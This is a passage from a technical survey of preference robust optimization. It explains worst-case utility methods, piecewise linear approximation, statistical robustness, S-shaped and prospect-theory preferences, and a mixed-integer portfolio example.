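The range converges to 16.67, the gamble's worst-case certainty equivalent. Fourteen steps narrow a range of 100 to less than one cent, so the method takes about as much computation as solving fourteen linear programs. A rule that requires the option to beat a fixed benchmark needs only one linear program, because the adviser replaces u(t) with the benchmark's expected utility and doesn't have to search for a sum of money.

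### Fitting a single function instead

An adviser could avoid the worst-case search by fitting one utility function to the client's answers and treating it as correct. An exponential function is convenient because it has only one parameter, which sets how risk-averse the client is.

Suppose the client finds a sure 50 exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of 100, so that u(50) = 0.6. The exponential function that fits this answer gives a sure 25 a utility of about 0.33, while the concave functions that fit it give anything from 0.3 to 0.4. If the choice is between a sure 25 and a 32 per cent chance of 100, an adviser who trusts the exponential fit recommends the sure 25, and one who uses PRO recommends the gamble. The client loses 0.02 in expected utility by following the exponential fit if u(25) is really 0.3, and 0.08 by following PRO if it is 0.4.

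When the client has given few answers, a family of curves with a single parameter fills in what the adviser doesn't know, and this works well if the client's curve is close to exponential. If it isn't, part of the error remains however many questions the client answers, since no member of the family has the right shape. The ambiguity set has no such limit, and well-chosen questions keep shrinking it around the true function. (The choice of questions matters too, and a later section takes it up.)

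Researchers can compare the two methods on a simulated client, because they know the client's true utility function and can use it to score every recommendation. In the simplest simulation, that function produces every answer, so there is always a function that fits them all. Such a test cannot show how the methods compare for people whose answers conflict or who have no fixed utility function.

### Piecewise linear approximation

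The exact method works only if the answers involve finitely many amounts. Some information about a client, such as the average height of u, depends on the whole curve and not just on finitely many of its values. Analysts then choose the breakpoints themselves and search only among functions that are straight between them. *Utility Preference Robust Optimization with Moment-Type Information Structure* develops this method for the moment-type sets of the last section and bounds the resulting error in the set, the optimal value and the decision. The method also works without concavity, but the computation is harder.

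The error depends on the spacing Δ between breakpoints and the upper limit L on the slope of u. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, u rises by at most LΔ. The curve and the straight segment both stay between the same two heights, so they differ by at most LΔ. A closer calculation lowers this bound to LΔ/4. With L = 0.02 and a breakpoint every 5 units, the segment is within 0.025 of the curve.

The argument is still incomplete, because the straightened function may no longer fit what the client said. A concave curve lies above its straight segments, so straightening lowers its average height, perhaps below a limit the client gave. The analyst then needs to know how far the straightened function is from the nearest function that satisfies all the conditions. Hoffman's lemma, a standard result about linear systems, bounds that distance by a constant times the amount by which the straightened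 function breaks the conditions. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) derives a new version of the lemma for systems whose unknown is a whole function.

Suppose every function in the true set is within ε, at every amount, of some function in the approximate set, and vice versa. Then using the approximate set changes each option's worst-case value by at most ε, and the best worst-case value also changes by at most ε. The option that looks best in the approximate problem therefore has a true worst-case value within 2ε of the best possible. That option may be quite different from the exact solution, because a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied portfolios ranks higher. This does little harm to a client who cares only about the guarantee, but it means the recommended portfolio is less precise than it looks.

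Badly placed breakpoints can also make the guarantee too high. Suppose u(50) is at least 0.6, and the analyst uses breakpoints at 0, 40, 80 and 100. An even chance of 25 or 75 has an exact worst-case utility of 0.55, from a curve that bends at 50. The analyst's functions can bend only at 40 and 80, so the lowest value among them is 0.5625. Because the search covers only part of the set, it can miss the least favourable function, so a cautious analyst subtracts the error bound from the computed value before promising it to the client. Adding every amount named in the queries to the breakpoints removes the error in this example.

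Another remedy is to bound the answer from both sides. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) does this in a related problem, where the curve is a probability weighting function. It solves the problem once with a piecewise linear curve that lies below the true one, and once with that curve raised by ε. The two solutions give a lower and an upper bound, and both converge to the exact value as ε approaches zero. The analyst can refine the breakpoints until the gap is small enough.

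When the ambiguity set is a ball around a guess, Liu and colleagues replace it with a ball of piecewise linear functions and bound the difference between the two. They also use a piecewise linear function as the guess, partly because it is easier to obtain from a customer. The analyst collects the customer's scores for a few outcomes, normalises them and joins them with straight lines.

Outcomes with several attributes, such as a cost and a delay, need many more breakpoints. If the total utility is a sum of one function per attribute, each function needs its own breakpoints. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) considers I breakpoints divided equally among m attributes, which leaves I/m for each. Keeping the same spacing for ten attributes as for one therefore takes about ten times as many breakpoints. If the value of one attribute depends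 on the level of another, a sum of separate functions no longer works. For two attributes, *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* divides the plane of outcomes into triangles and makes the utility function linear on each triangle.

### Errors in the data about outcomes

The programs so far take the scenarios and their probabilities as given. In practice, an adviser usually takes them from records of past returns, which may contain mistakes. Guo and Xu (2020), in *Statistical Robustness in Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models*, ask whether the results can still be trusted. Let P be the true distribution and Q the distribution that produces the faulty records. The adviser computes the best worst-case value from N records drawn from Q. Guo and Xu compare this with the value that N clean records from P would have given, although nobody has those records.

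When the range of outcomes is bounded, a few wrong records have a limited effect. Normalised utilities lie between 0 and 1, so if the adviser uses 50 equally likely records, one wrong record changes the expected utility of any option by at most 0.02, whichever utility function applies. The best worst-case value therefore changes by at most 0.02 too. In the earlier example, the sure 45 was ahead of the even chance by 0.04 and doesn't depend on the records, so one wrong record could not reverse the choice.

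Without bounds on the outcomes, a single extreme record can do much more damage, depending on the tails of the utility function. Suppose one record in 10,000 wrongly shows a gain of 10,000 instead of 0. The error raises the expected utility by 1 if u(x) = x, but by only 0.01 if u(x) = √x for gains. If the record instead wrongly shows a loss of 10,000, the expected utility falls by 1 if u is linear for losses, by 0.01 if u(x) = −√(−x), and by 10,000 if u(x) = −x².

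Guo and Xu use this kind of reasoning for whole sets of functions. They start from a gauge function φ, which must grow at least as fast as the utility of any option's payoff under any function in U. Their distance between P and Q has two parts. One is the Prokhorov distance, which is small when the two distributions give similar probabilities to similar outcomes, and the other is the difference between the averages of φ under P and Q. The estimate is statistically robust if, for any tolerance ε, there are a distance δ and a sample size N₀ such that

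$$d_\varphi(P,Q)\le\delta\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ d_{\text{Prok}}\big(\text{law of } \vartheta(P_N),\ \text{law of } \vartheta(Q_N)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } N\ge N_0$$

Here P_N and Q_N are the clean and faulty samples, and ϑ is the best worst-case value. The definition compares the distributions of the two estimates because any single sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Wu and Xu make the same comparison for their modified certainty equivalent.

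The property holds if the payoffs do not grow too fast with the data, the functions in U are continuous to a uniform degree, and the average of φ^p, for some p > 1, stays below a fixed limit for all the distributions considered. The continuity condition is met if the slopes of all the functions in U stay within a common limit. For the recommended decision to be robust as well, Guo and Xu require the best decision to be unique.

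These conditions are easier to meet when utility grows more slowly in the tails. In one of their examples, the payoff is between one and two times a random amount t, and all the utility functions are S-shaped with exponents of at most ½. It is then enough for the average of √(2|t| + 2) in the faulty data to be nearly right. With u(t) = t, the average of 2|t| + 2 must be nearly right, which is a stricter condition. A risk-averse client benefits from slower growth only for large gains, because a concave increasing function that is not constant must fall at least in proportion to the size of large losses. An adviser to such a client should therefore check the largest recorded losses with particular care.

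Guo and Xu acknowledge that δ is hard to identify for a given ε when P is unknown. They derive an explicit bound by making additional assumptions about how fast the payoff and utility functions can change with the data. For example, if changing a record by one unit never changes any utility by more than 0.02, and the records are wrong by one unit on average, no expected utility is off by more than 0.02. They also prove that estimates from samples converge uniformly as the samples grow, which supports using a finite list of scenarios in the linear program when the true distribution is continuous.

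Zhang (2020), in *Multi-Attribute Preference Robust Utility Based Shortfall Risk Optimization*, obtains similar results for shortfall risk, the least capital needed to bring the risk of a financial position below a chosen level. Zhang takes the worst case over the functions that describe how bad losses are.

### When the probabilities are ambiguous too

Statistical robustness concerns the reliability of an ordinary PRO answer when the data are slightly wrong. An adviser with more serious doubts can include the probabilities in the worst case. The simpler version of this idea keeps the utility function known and replaces the distribution with a set D of plausible ones. Delage (2015), in *Model Ambiguity in the Expected Utility Framework*, describes this approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, which values each decision under the distribution in D that is worst for it. With doubt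 about utility as well, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{u\in U,\;P\in D}\ E_P[u(h(x,\xi))]$$

The extra caution can change the recommendation. Suppose u(50) is at least 0.6, and the client can choose between a sure 43 and a lottery that pays 75 or 25. The sure 43 has a worst-case utility of 0.516. If the lottery's two payoffs are equally likely, its worst-case utility is 0.55, so the adviser recommends the lottery. If the probability of 75 could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the lottery's worst-case utility falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the adviser recommends the sure 43.

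The computation is harder when both the probabilities and the utilities are unknown. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so it is linear in the unknowns only if one of the two is known. Otherwise it contains products of unknowns, and the adviser can't use the linear program as it stands.

The problem remains manageable if D is a short list of distributions. The adviser can write the dual constraints once for each distribution, with the same x in all of them, and maximise the smallest of the resulting values, which is still one linear program. If D is a region with flat sides, the worst distribution is always at one of its corners, but there may be too many corners to list. With 50 scenarios whose probabilities can each be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, D has about 126 trillion corners.

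Even then, finding the worst corner for a given portfolio is easy, because u is increasing. Whatever the client's function, the least favourable distribution gives probability 0.03 to each of the 25 lowest payoffs and 0.01 to each of the others. The adviser can start with a list of one distribution, solve for the best portfolio, add the distribution that is worst for that portfolio, and solve again, stopping when the worst distribution is already on the list. This shortcut requires each probability to have its own separate limits. If D contains all distributions with a certain average return, for example, the worst distribution may depend on the utility function, and the adviser can no longer do the two searches separately.

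Haskell, Fu and Dessouky (2016), in *Ambiguity in risk preferences in robust stochastic optimization*, study the joint problem for risk-averse decision makers. In their duality theory, the multipliers are random utility functions, which can differ between scenarios. These functions arise because a scenario's unknown probability multiplied by the unknown u acts like a separate utility function for that scenario. They evaluate the problem exactly in some special cases and use easier, relaxed versions in general. They apply the model to portfolios and to the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing demand.

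## What changes when the person takes risks to avoid losses?

If a client's utility function is S-shaped, an adviser can still evaluate any given option with a linear program, but finding the best option becomes much harder. The last section relied on concavity for both tasks, but an S-shaped function is convex for losses, so the worst-case value of a portfolio can rise and fall several times as the adviser changes the shares. The adviser also needs to choose the ambiguity set more carefully, because the S-shape alone hardly restricts how bad a moderate loss is compared with a large one.

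### The worst case for a given option

Armbruster and Delage cover S-shaped functions in their Theorem 3.2. As before, let y₁, y₂, … be the amounts named in the queries, together with the worst and best outcomes and now also 0, and let αⱼ = u(yⱼ). For gains, the lowest concave curve through the fixed points still consists of straight segments. For losses, straight segments form the highest convex curve through the points, so the adviser needs another description of the lowest one.

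Theorem 3.2 uses supporting lines, which touch a convex curve at one point and never rise above it. If the adviser knows one supporting line at each fixed point, the lowest possible curve follows whichever of these lines is highest.

Suppose outcomes run from −100 to 100, with u(−100) = 0, u(−50) = 0.25 and u(0) = 2/3. A supporting line at −50 must have a slope between 0.005 and 0.0083, since a flatter line would pass above the curve at −100 and a steeper one would pass above it at 0. The lowest utilities of −75 and −25 are 0.125 and 0.375 with the flattest line, and 0.042 and 0.458 with the steepest, so no single curve is lowest at both amounts. The steepest line is the least favourable if the option is more likely to lose 75 than 25, and the flattest line is if the option is more likely to lose 25.

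The program therefore chooses the slopes mⱼ of the supporting lines along with the utilities αⱼ. If vᵢ is the utility of the payoff hᵢ in scenario i, it minimises

$$\sum_i p_i v_i$$

subject to

$$v_i \ \ge\ \alpha_j+m_j(h_i-y_j)\qquad\text{for every loss } h_i \text{ and every } y_j\le 0$$

$$\alpha_k\ \ge\ \alpha_j+m_j(y_k-y_j),\quad m_j\ge 0\qquad\text{for all } y_j,\,y_k\le 0$$

The first condition keeps the utility of each loss on or above all the supporting lines, and the second keeps the lines below the fixed points. The conditions for gains, queries and normalisation are the same as in the last section. Because the option is given, each hᵢ is a known number, so every condition is linear in the unknowns. The adviser puts an upper limit on each mⱼ to restrict how steep the curve for losses can be.

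### A set that is too wide for losses

Suppose the adviser knows only that u is S-shaped, with u(−100) = 0, u(0) = 2/3 and u(100) = 1. These values make losing 100 twice as bad as gaining 100 is good. The client must choose between two bets with even odds, one to gain or lose 50 and the other to gain or lose 100. As an earlier section showed, neither bet is better under every S-shaped function.

The larger bet has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the function. For the smaller bet, the lowest possible utility of a gain of 50 is 5/6, which is halfway between 2/3 and 1. The lowest possible utility of a loss of 50 is 0, because a convex curve can stay flat from −100 to −50 and then climb to 2/3 at 0. The worst-case value of the smaller bet is therefore

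$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56\ =\ 0.417$$

and the adviser recommends the larger bet.

Now suppose the adviser also limits the slope for losses to 0.008 per unit of money, which is 1.2 times the average slope between −100 and 0. A loss of 50 then has a utility of at least 2/3 − 50·0.008 = 0.267. The smaller bet is worth at least ½(0.267 + 0.833) = 0.55, so the recommendation reverses. Any limit below 0.01 has the same effect.

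Without the limit, the adviser recommends the larger bet because the client might be someone for whom losing 50 is as bad as losing 100. Such people are probably rare. If the utility of losses follows a power curve, the smaller bet is better whenever the exponent is above about 0.42, and Imai and colleagues reported an average estimate of 0.71.

The three known utilities constrain the loss side so little that the size of a loss does not affect its worst-case utility. Even a loss of 1 could have a utility of 0, if utility rose from 0 to 2/3 entirely between a loss of 1 and no loss. An even chance of gaining 99 or losing 1 therefore has a worst-case utility of 0.498, so the adviser would recommend an even chance of gaining or losing 100 instead, which has a utility of 0.5. But if the client could refuse to gamble, the adviser would advise against an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 1, because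 its worst-case utility of 0.5 is below the 2/3 for doing nothing. The rule can thus make the adviser far too cautious about small losses and, when some risk of loss is unavoidable, not nearly cautious enough about large ones.

The adviser can close this gap by asking a question instead of assuming a slope limit. Suppose the client would rather lose 50 for certain than face a 70 per cent chance of losing 100. The gamble has utility 0.3·2/3 = 0.2, so u(−50) is at least 0.2. The smaller bet is then worth at least 0.517, which is enough to reverse the recommendation. It would be less useful to ask whether the client prefers a sure loss of 50 to an even chance of losing 100. Everyone with an S-shaped function finds that gamble at least as good as the sure loss, so the expected answer would add nothing to the adviser's assumptions.

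The result also depends on the adviser's criterion. With the original set and no slope limit, the other rules recommend the smaller bet.

| Rule | ±50 | ±100 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 0.417 | 0.5 | ±100 |
| Lowest expected utility, slope for losses at most 0.008 | 0.55 | 0.5 | ±50 |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | −18.75 | −25 | ±50 |
| Largest regret | 0.083 | 0.167 | ±50 |

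The function that gives the smaller bet its lowest expected utility lowers the bet's value much less when the adviser measures in money. Under that function a loss of 50 is very bad, but slightly smaller losses are nearly as bad, so the bet is equivalent to a sure loss of 18.75. The larger bet is at its worst when u is a straight line for losses, when it is equivalent to a sure loss of 25.

### Why the best option is hard to find

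When u is concave, a portfolio's expected utility is a concave function of its shares, and so is the minimum over many such functions. Such a function has no separate peaks, so if no small change to the portfolio improves it, no large change does either.

This fails for S-shaped functions. Suppose the client can choose any stake s from 0 to 100 on a coin toss that wins or loses s, and the adviser keeps the slope limit of 0.008. The worst-case utility is

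$$W(s)=\begin{cases}\tfrac23-0.00233\,s & \text{if } s\le 83.3\\[2pt] \tfrac13+\tfrac{s}{600} & \text{if } s\ge 83.3\end{cases}$$

The worst-case value falls from 0.667 at a stake of 0 to 0.472 at 83.3, and then rises to 0.5 at 100. Beyond 83.3, a larger loss doesn't lower the worst-case value any further, because the loss already has a utility of 0, while a larger gain still raises it. A search that starts at a stake of 90 and keeps making small improvements will stop at 100 and miss the much better stake of 0.

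The adviser can plot the curve when there is only one stake to choose. With eight assets and dozens of scenarios, there may be many peaks. Armbruster and Delage's program evaluates one portfolio at a time, so it cannot show whether a better peak exists elsewhere. It solves the whole problem when the client has a short list of options, because the adviser can evaluate each one.

### A mixed-integer program

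Hu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that software can search through all the peaks. Their set contains every increasing function whose slope lies between given limits g₁(t) and g₂(t) and which satisfies moment-type conditions, ∫ψⱼ du ≤ cⱼ. With u read as the distribution of a random target t, as before, expected utility is

$$E[u(h(x,\xi))]=\int \Pr\big(h(x,\xi)\ge t\big)\,du(t)$$

For a given x, the least favourable u is hard to find directly because the conditions link its slopes at different amounts. A Lagrangian dual removes the links by putting a price μⱼ ≥ 0 on each condition, and a price μ₀ of either sign on the requirement that u rises by exactly 1. Let

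$$L(t)=\Pr\big(h(x,\xi)\ge t\big)+\mu_0+\sum_j \mu_j\psi_j(t)$$

With the prices fixed, the least favourable slope at t is the lower limit g₁(t) if L(t) is positive and the upper limit g₂(t) if L(t) is negative. This gives the value

$$\int g_1(t)\,[L(t)]^+dt-\int g_2(t)\,[L(t)]^-dt-\mu_0-\sum_j c_j\mu_j$$

where [L]⁺ is the positive part of L and [L]⁻ the size of its negative part. For any prices, this value is no higher than the worst-case expected utility of x. Hu and colleagues prove that the best prices make the two equal, provided that some function satisfies all the conditions with room to spare. The adviser can therefore maximise over x and the prices together, and no longer has to handle a minimum inside a maximum.

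The integrals still run over infinitely many amounts, so Hu and colleagues draw N amounts t₁, …, t_N at random and replace each integral with an average over them. These amounts are possible targets, separate from the scenarios for market returns. As N grows, the estimated optimal value converges to the true one, and if the best solution is unique, the probability of an error above any given size falls exponentially.

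The remaining difficulty is that the probability of reaching a target jumps as x changes. For each scenario i and sampled amount tⱼ, the program includes an unknown rᵢⱼ that must be 0 or 1, and a linear condition forces it to be 1 if the payoff in scenario i is below tⱼ. The probability of reaching tⱼ is then the sum of pᵢ(1 − rᵢⱼ) over the scenarios. If the payoffs are linear in x, everything else is linear too, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program. A solver splits this program into cases according to the values of the 0-or-1 unknowns, and discards any case whose upper bound is below the best solution found so far. Given enough time, it can therefore prove that no better solution exists. The method does not depend on the shape of u, so it works for any increasing function, including S-shaped ones.

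### John's reference function

The example is John, the investor from earlier sections who puts one dollar into index funds. Hu and colleagues describe his attitude by a smooth S-shaped reference function. With x as his gain or loss on the dollar, it is

$$u_{\#}(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac23+\dfrac13\cdot\dfrac{1-e^{-3x}}{1-e^{-3}} & \text{if } 0\le x\le 1\\[8pt] \dfrac23-\dfrac23\cdot\dfrac{1-e^{0.995x}}{1-e^{-0.995}} & \text{if } -1\le x<0\end{cases}$$

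The coefficient 3 sets his risk aversion for gains. John also chooses a loss-to-gain ratio of 2, based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. The coefficient 0.995 then follows from requiring the two pieces to have the same slope where they meet.

Because the curve has no kink, the ratio of 2 holds only for a gain or loss of a whole dollar. Losing 50 cents lowers John's utility by about 1.5 times as much as gaining 50 cents raises it, and for 10 cents the ratio is only 1.1. Modelling a client who strongly dislikes even small losses requires a utility function with a kink at the reference point.

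The slope of John's true function can be anywhere from 1 − κ/2 to 1 + κ times the reference slope, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, the true function can be between half and twice as steep as the reference. John's two estimates of expected utility, one for a uniform outcome and one for an outcome weighted towards high payoffs, restrict the set of possible functions further.

Without John's estimates, one function would be the worst case for every portfolio. At κ = 1, this function is half as steep as the reference for losses and twice as steep for gains, so losing the dollar lowers utility by 1/3 and doubling it raises utility by 2/3. An adviser relying on the band alone would therefore choose John's portfolio as if he cared twice as much about gains as about losses. John's estimates exclude this function because it gives the uniform outcome a utility of about 0.48, and he put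 it at no less than 0.5.

### The test on eight assets

Hu and colleagues computed John's best portfolio from 22 years of returns on eight assets, treating each year as equally likely. The assets were Treasury bills, long-term government bonds, corporate bonds, gold and four stock indices (the S&P 500, the Wilshire 5000, the NASDAQ and the EAFE, which tracks foreign stocks).

For κ up to 0.3, no utility function satisfies all the conditions, because the band is too narrow to fit John's estimate for the uniform outcome. It becomes wide enough when κ reaches about 0.37. At κ = 0.4 the set of utility functions that satisfy the conditions is still tiny, and the best portfolio has 54 per cent in foreign stocks and 39 per cent in the Wilshire 5000. From κ = 0.5 upwards, the NASDAQ replaces the Wilshire 5000 and the proportions hardly change. At κ = 1, John holds 58 per cent in foreign stocks and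 41 per cent in the NASDAQ.

This is a risky portfolio for someone who dislikes losses. In the worst of the 22 years it would have lost about 27 per cent. Treasury bills never lost money in those years, but they have a lower worst-case value. The best worst-case value at κ = 1 is about 0.64, which is less than the 2/3 that John's reference function gives to keeping the dollar. The set must therefore contain functions that give the kept dollar less than 0.64, and people with these functions are less averse to losses than John's reference function implies. Treasury bills do badly under such functions, so guarding against them favours stocks, just as the cautious rule favoured the riskier option in the choice between ±50 and ±100.

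As κ rose from 0.4 to 1, the cost of ambiguity (the fall in the best worst-case value as the set grows) increased at a decreasing rate, as the theorem from an earlier section predicts. But the portfolio changed very little between κ = 0.5 and κ = 1. Narrowing the set over that range would let the adviser promise John a higher value but leave him with nearly the same investments. The cost of ambiguity can therefore overstate what more information is worth to the client.

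The computation was slow. These are the results at κ = 1 on a two-core desktop computer, with a limit of ten hours.

| Sampled amounts | Yes-or-no unknowns | Time | Best worst-case value | NASDAQ | Foreign stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3,300 | 57 seconds | 0.6522 | 58.5% | 39.3% |
| 300 | 6,600 | 3.5 minutes | 0.6434 | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| 600 | 13,200 | 13 minutes | 0.6466 | 41.0% | 58.9% |
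| 900 | 19,800 | 2.9 hours | 0.6438 | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| 1,200 | 26,400 | over 10 hours | 0.6438 | 57.6% | 41.2% |
| 1,800 | 39,600 | over 10 hours | 0.6438 | 57.5% | 41.5% |

The value settles at 0.6438, but the two main holdings swap weights between 150 and 300 samples and again between 900 and 1,200. Only their combined share is stable, although Hu and colleagues describe the allocation to these two assets as stable. The two portfolios are probably separate local maxima with almost equal values, so small changes in the sample determine which is higher. The difference would matter little to John, because over the 22 years both portfolios return about 13 per cent on average and their worst losses are 27 and 29 per cent.

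In the runs that finished, the solver found the optimal portfolio after 27 per cent of the total time on average and spent the rest proving that it was optimal. Hu and colleagues provide a shortcut. They solve the problem with a small sample, keep that portfolio while they solve for the other unknowns with the large sample, and then hold the yes-or-no unknowns fixed while they improve the portfolio. The shortcut came within 0.18 per cent of the best known value on average and took less than 2 per cent of the time. An adviser who doesn't need a proof of optimality could use the shortcut alone.

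### Later algorithms

The number of yes-or-no unknowns falls sharply if the utility function is piecewise linear with few breakpoints. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* uses one such unknown for each scenario and each segment of the curve, to record which segment the payoff falls on. With 20 breakpoints and 24 scenarios, there are 456 yes-or-no unknowns, compared with thousands in John's problem. The dual of the search for the worst-case function is linear in the remaining unknowns, so a single mixed-integer linear program finds both the portfolio and its worst-case value. The method assumes no particular shape, so it also covers S-shaped functions.

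The same paper reduces conservatism by limiting how far the worst-case function can depart from a central one. The central function is the analytic centre of the set, a point chosen to lie well inside all the limits that the client's answers impose. The paper describes each function by its increments between breakpoints and offers two ways to restrict them:

- A budget Γ sets how many increments may use their full range. When Γ is a whole number, the others stay at their central values.
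- A parameter γ gives the increments different fractions of their ranges. With nine increments and γ = 0.5, the fractions are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on down to 0.33, and the program assigns them in the least favourable way. At γ = 1, every increment has its full range.

A simplified version of the idea changes the choice between ±50 and ±100. The possible utilities are 0 to 1/3 for a loss of 50 and 5/6 to 1 for a gain of 50, so the central values are 1/6 and 11/12. At those values, the smaller bet is worth 0.54. If both utilities can move a fraction w of the way from the centre to their lower limits, the bet's worst-case value is 0.54 − 0.125w, and the adviser recommends it as long as w is below 1/3. However, the smaller set of utilities may exclude the client's true function. The paper acknowledges this risk and argues that γ reduces it, because no increment has to stay exactly at its central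 value.

In the paper's tests, a simulated investor with an S-shaped function answered up to 50 questions, and the program then chose among ten financial indices using a 24-month window of data. The best worst-case value fell almost in a straight line as γ rose from 0.2 to 1. The window then moved forward one month at a time until the end of 2019. For two different S-shaped functions, the investor's accumulated wealth stayed close to what the true function would have produced, and γ made little difference. For a concave function, wealth under the full worst case (γ = 1) differed more noticeably from that benchmark.

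These results are encouraging about the computation but are weak evidence about real portfolios, because an investor cannot directly buy four of the ten indices: the VIX, which measures expected stock-market volatility, and three Treasury yields.

### When the reference point is uncertain

In all the S-shaped sets so far, the utility functions turn from convex to concave at a known reference point. In practice, a client may measure gains and losses from their present wealth, from the price they paid for an investment, or from what they expected to earn.

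Changing the reference point can reverse a client's preferences. Suppose the client can have a sure 10 or an even chance of 20 or nothing. If the reference point is 0, both options contain only gains, and everyone with an S-shaped function finds the sure 10 at least as good. If the client was counting on a bonus of 20, the reference point is 20, every outcome below it is a loss, and everyone with an S-shaped function finds the gamble at least as good.

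An adviser with a few candidate reference points can solve Armbruster and Delage's program once for each and use the lowest value. But allowing for several reference points may make the guarantee less useful, so asking the client about the reference point first is worthwhile.

Simple choices can help to locate the reference point. The adviser offers a choice between a sure sum x and an even chance of x − 10 or x + 10, for several values of x. A client with an S-shaped function who strictly prefers the gamble must have a reference point above x − 10, because otherwise all three outcomes would lie on the concave part of the curve. Similarly, a client who strictly prefers the sure sum must have a reference point below x + 10. If the client takes the gamble at x = 0 and the sure sum at x = 30, the reference point lies between −10 and 40. Questions near the reference point cannot narrow this range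 much further, since loss aversion can make a client refuse the gamble there too.

A wide band around a reference function already allows for moderate mistakes. In John's case, if we ignore his two estimates, the turning point of the curve can move by up to about 25 cents in either direction and the curve's slope will stay within the band at κ = 1. The modified polyhedral method needs no turning point, but the client has to answer more questions.

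A moving reference point is harder to allow for. Suppose a client has lost 50 since January and is now offered an even chance of gaining or losing another 50. If they still count from January, the choice is between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, and an S-shaped function favours the gamble. If they have accepted the loss and count from their present wealth, loss aversion leads them to refuse the same bet.

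Questioning methods usually assume that the reference point does not shift. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) extend their method from concave to S-shaped functions, but they assume the client's true function stays the same throughout the interview. If the questions move the reference point, for example by leading the client to expect a gain, the adviser may combine answers that belong to different functions.

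For decisions over several periods, Liu and colleagues build a separate ambiguity set for each stage from what the adviser knows about the client's preferences at that stage. With separate sets, an adviser could let the curve turn at a different amount after a loss than after a gain. The adviser would still have to find out how quickly the client gets used to a loss, and answers the client gave before the loss may not predict this well.

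## What if the person also misweighs probabilities?

If a client misweighs probabilities, each of their answers can depend on three unknown functions: a utility function, a weighting function for losses and another for gains. An adviser can take the worst case over all three, but the calculation then multiplies unknowns together, so a linear program can no longer solve it directly. The adviser also has to decide whether to base the recommendation on the client's distorted probabilities or the stated ones.

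### Cumulative prospect theory

Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The curvature of the value function alone doesn't explain this. With an exponent of 0.88, losing 4,000 is 1.29 times as bad as losing 3,000, so the gamble is 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03 times as bad as the sure loss. But if people treat 80 per cent as about 67 per cent, the gamble is only 0.86 times as bad, and we would expect them to prefer it.

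Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, includes this effect. It keeps an S-shaped utility function with u(0) = 0 and adds a weighting function g₋ for losses and another, g₊, for gains. Each rises from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. List the outcomes from worst to best, and let qᵢ be the probability of xᵢ or anything worse, with q₀ = 0. The value of the lottery is

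$$V=\sum_{x_i<0}\big[g_-(q_i)-g_-(q_{i-1})\big]u(x_i)+\sum_{x_i\ge 0}\big[g_+(1-q_{i-1})-g_+(1-q_i)\big]u(x_i)$$

The weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Suppose a lottery pays 100 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the top prize gets a weight of g₊(0.1) = 0.19, and the middle prize gets g₊(0.5) − g₊(0.1) = 0.23. A top prize with probability 0.4 would get 0.37.

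Both functions usually have an inverse S-shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 1 per cent adds 5.5 percentage points to its weight, slightly more than raising it from 40 to 50 per cent does.

When a lottery mixes gains and losses, its weights need not add up to 1. For example, a coin toss between a gain and a loss has weights of 0.42 and 0.45, which add up to 0.87. Adding 7 to every utility would therefore raise the value of the toss by 6.1 but that of a sure sum by 7, which could change their ranking. Under CPT the adviser can still choose the scale of u, but must keep its zero at the reference point. The earlier normalisation, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, therefore needs a correction.

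### How much the estimates vary

Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, collect published estimates of the weighting functions. Most of them use one of two formulas:

$$g(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad g(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

A lower γ makes the distortion stronger, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. For gains, Camerer and Ho estimated γ in the first formula at 0.56, Tversky and Kahneman at 0.61, and Wu and Gonzalez at 0.71. For the second formula, Tversky and Fox estimated γ at 0.69 and Gonzalez and Wu at 0.44, both with δ = 0.77. These estimates are easier to compare when converted to probability weights.

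| Estimate for gains | Weight of a 1% chance | of a 50% chance | of a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Ho | 6.7% | 39% | 66% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 5.5% | 42% | 71% |
| Wu and Gonzalez | 3.6% | 46% | 79% |
| Tversky and Fox | 3.1% | 44% | 78% |
| Gonzalez and Wu | 9.3% | 44% | 67% |

The studies give fairly similar estimates of the weight people put on an even chance, but their estimates for a 1 per cent chance differ by a factor of three. Bets A and B have even odds, so the distortion matters little for them. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the two bets tie at λ = 1.32 instead of 1.43. The distortion matters much more for advice on insurance or lottery tickets, which usually involve small chances.

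### Shortfall risk

Research on unknown weighting functions has mostly asked how much capital a risky position needs. The shortfall risk of a position is the smallest cash injection that makes it acceptable. If ξ is the loss, counted as a positive number, and ℓ is an increasing loss function, it equals

$$\rho(\xi)=\inf\{\,m:\ E[\ell(\xi-m)]\le c\,\}$$

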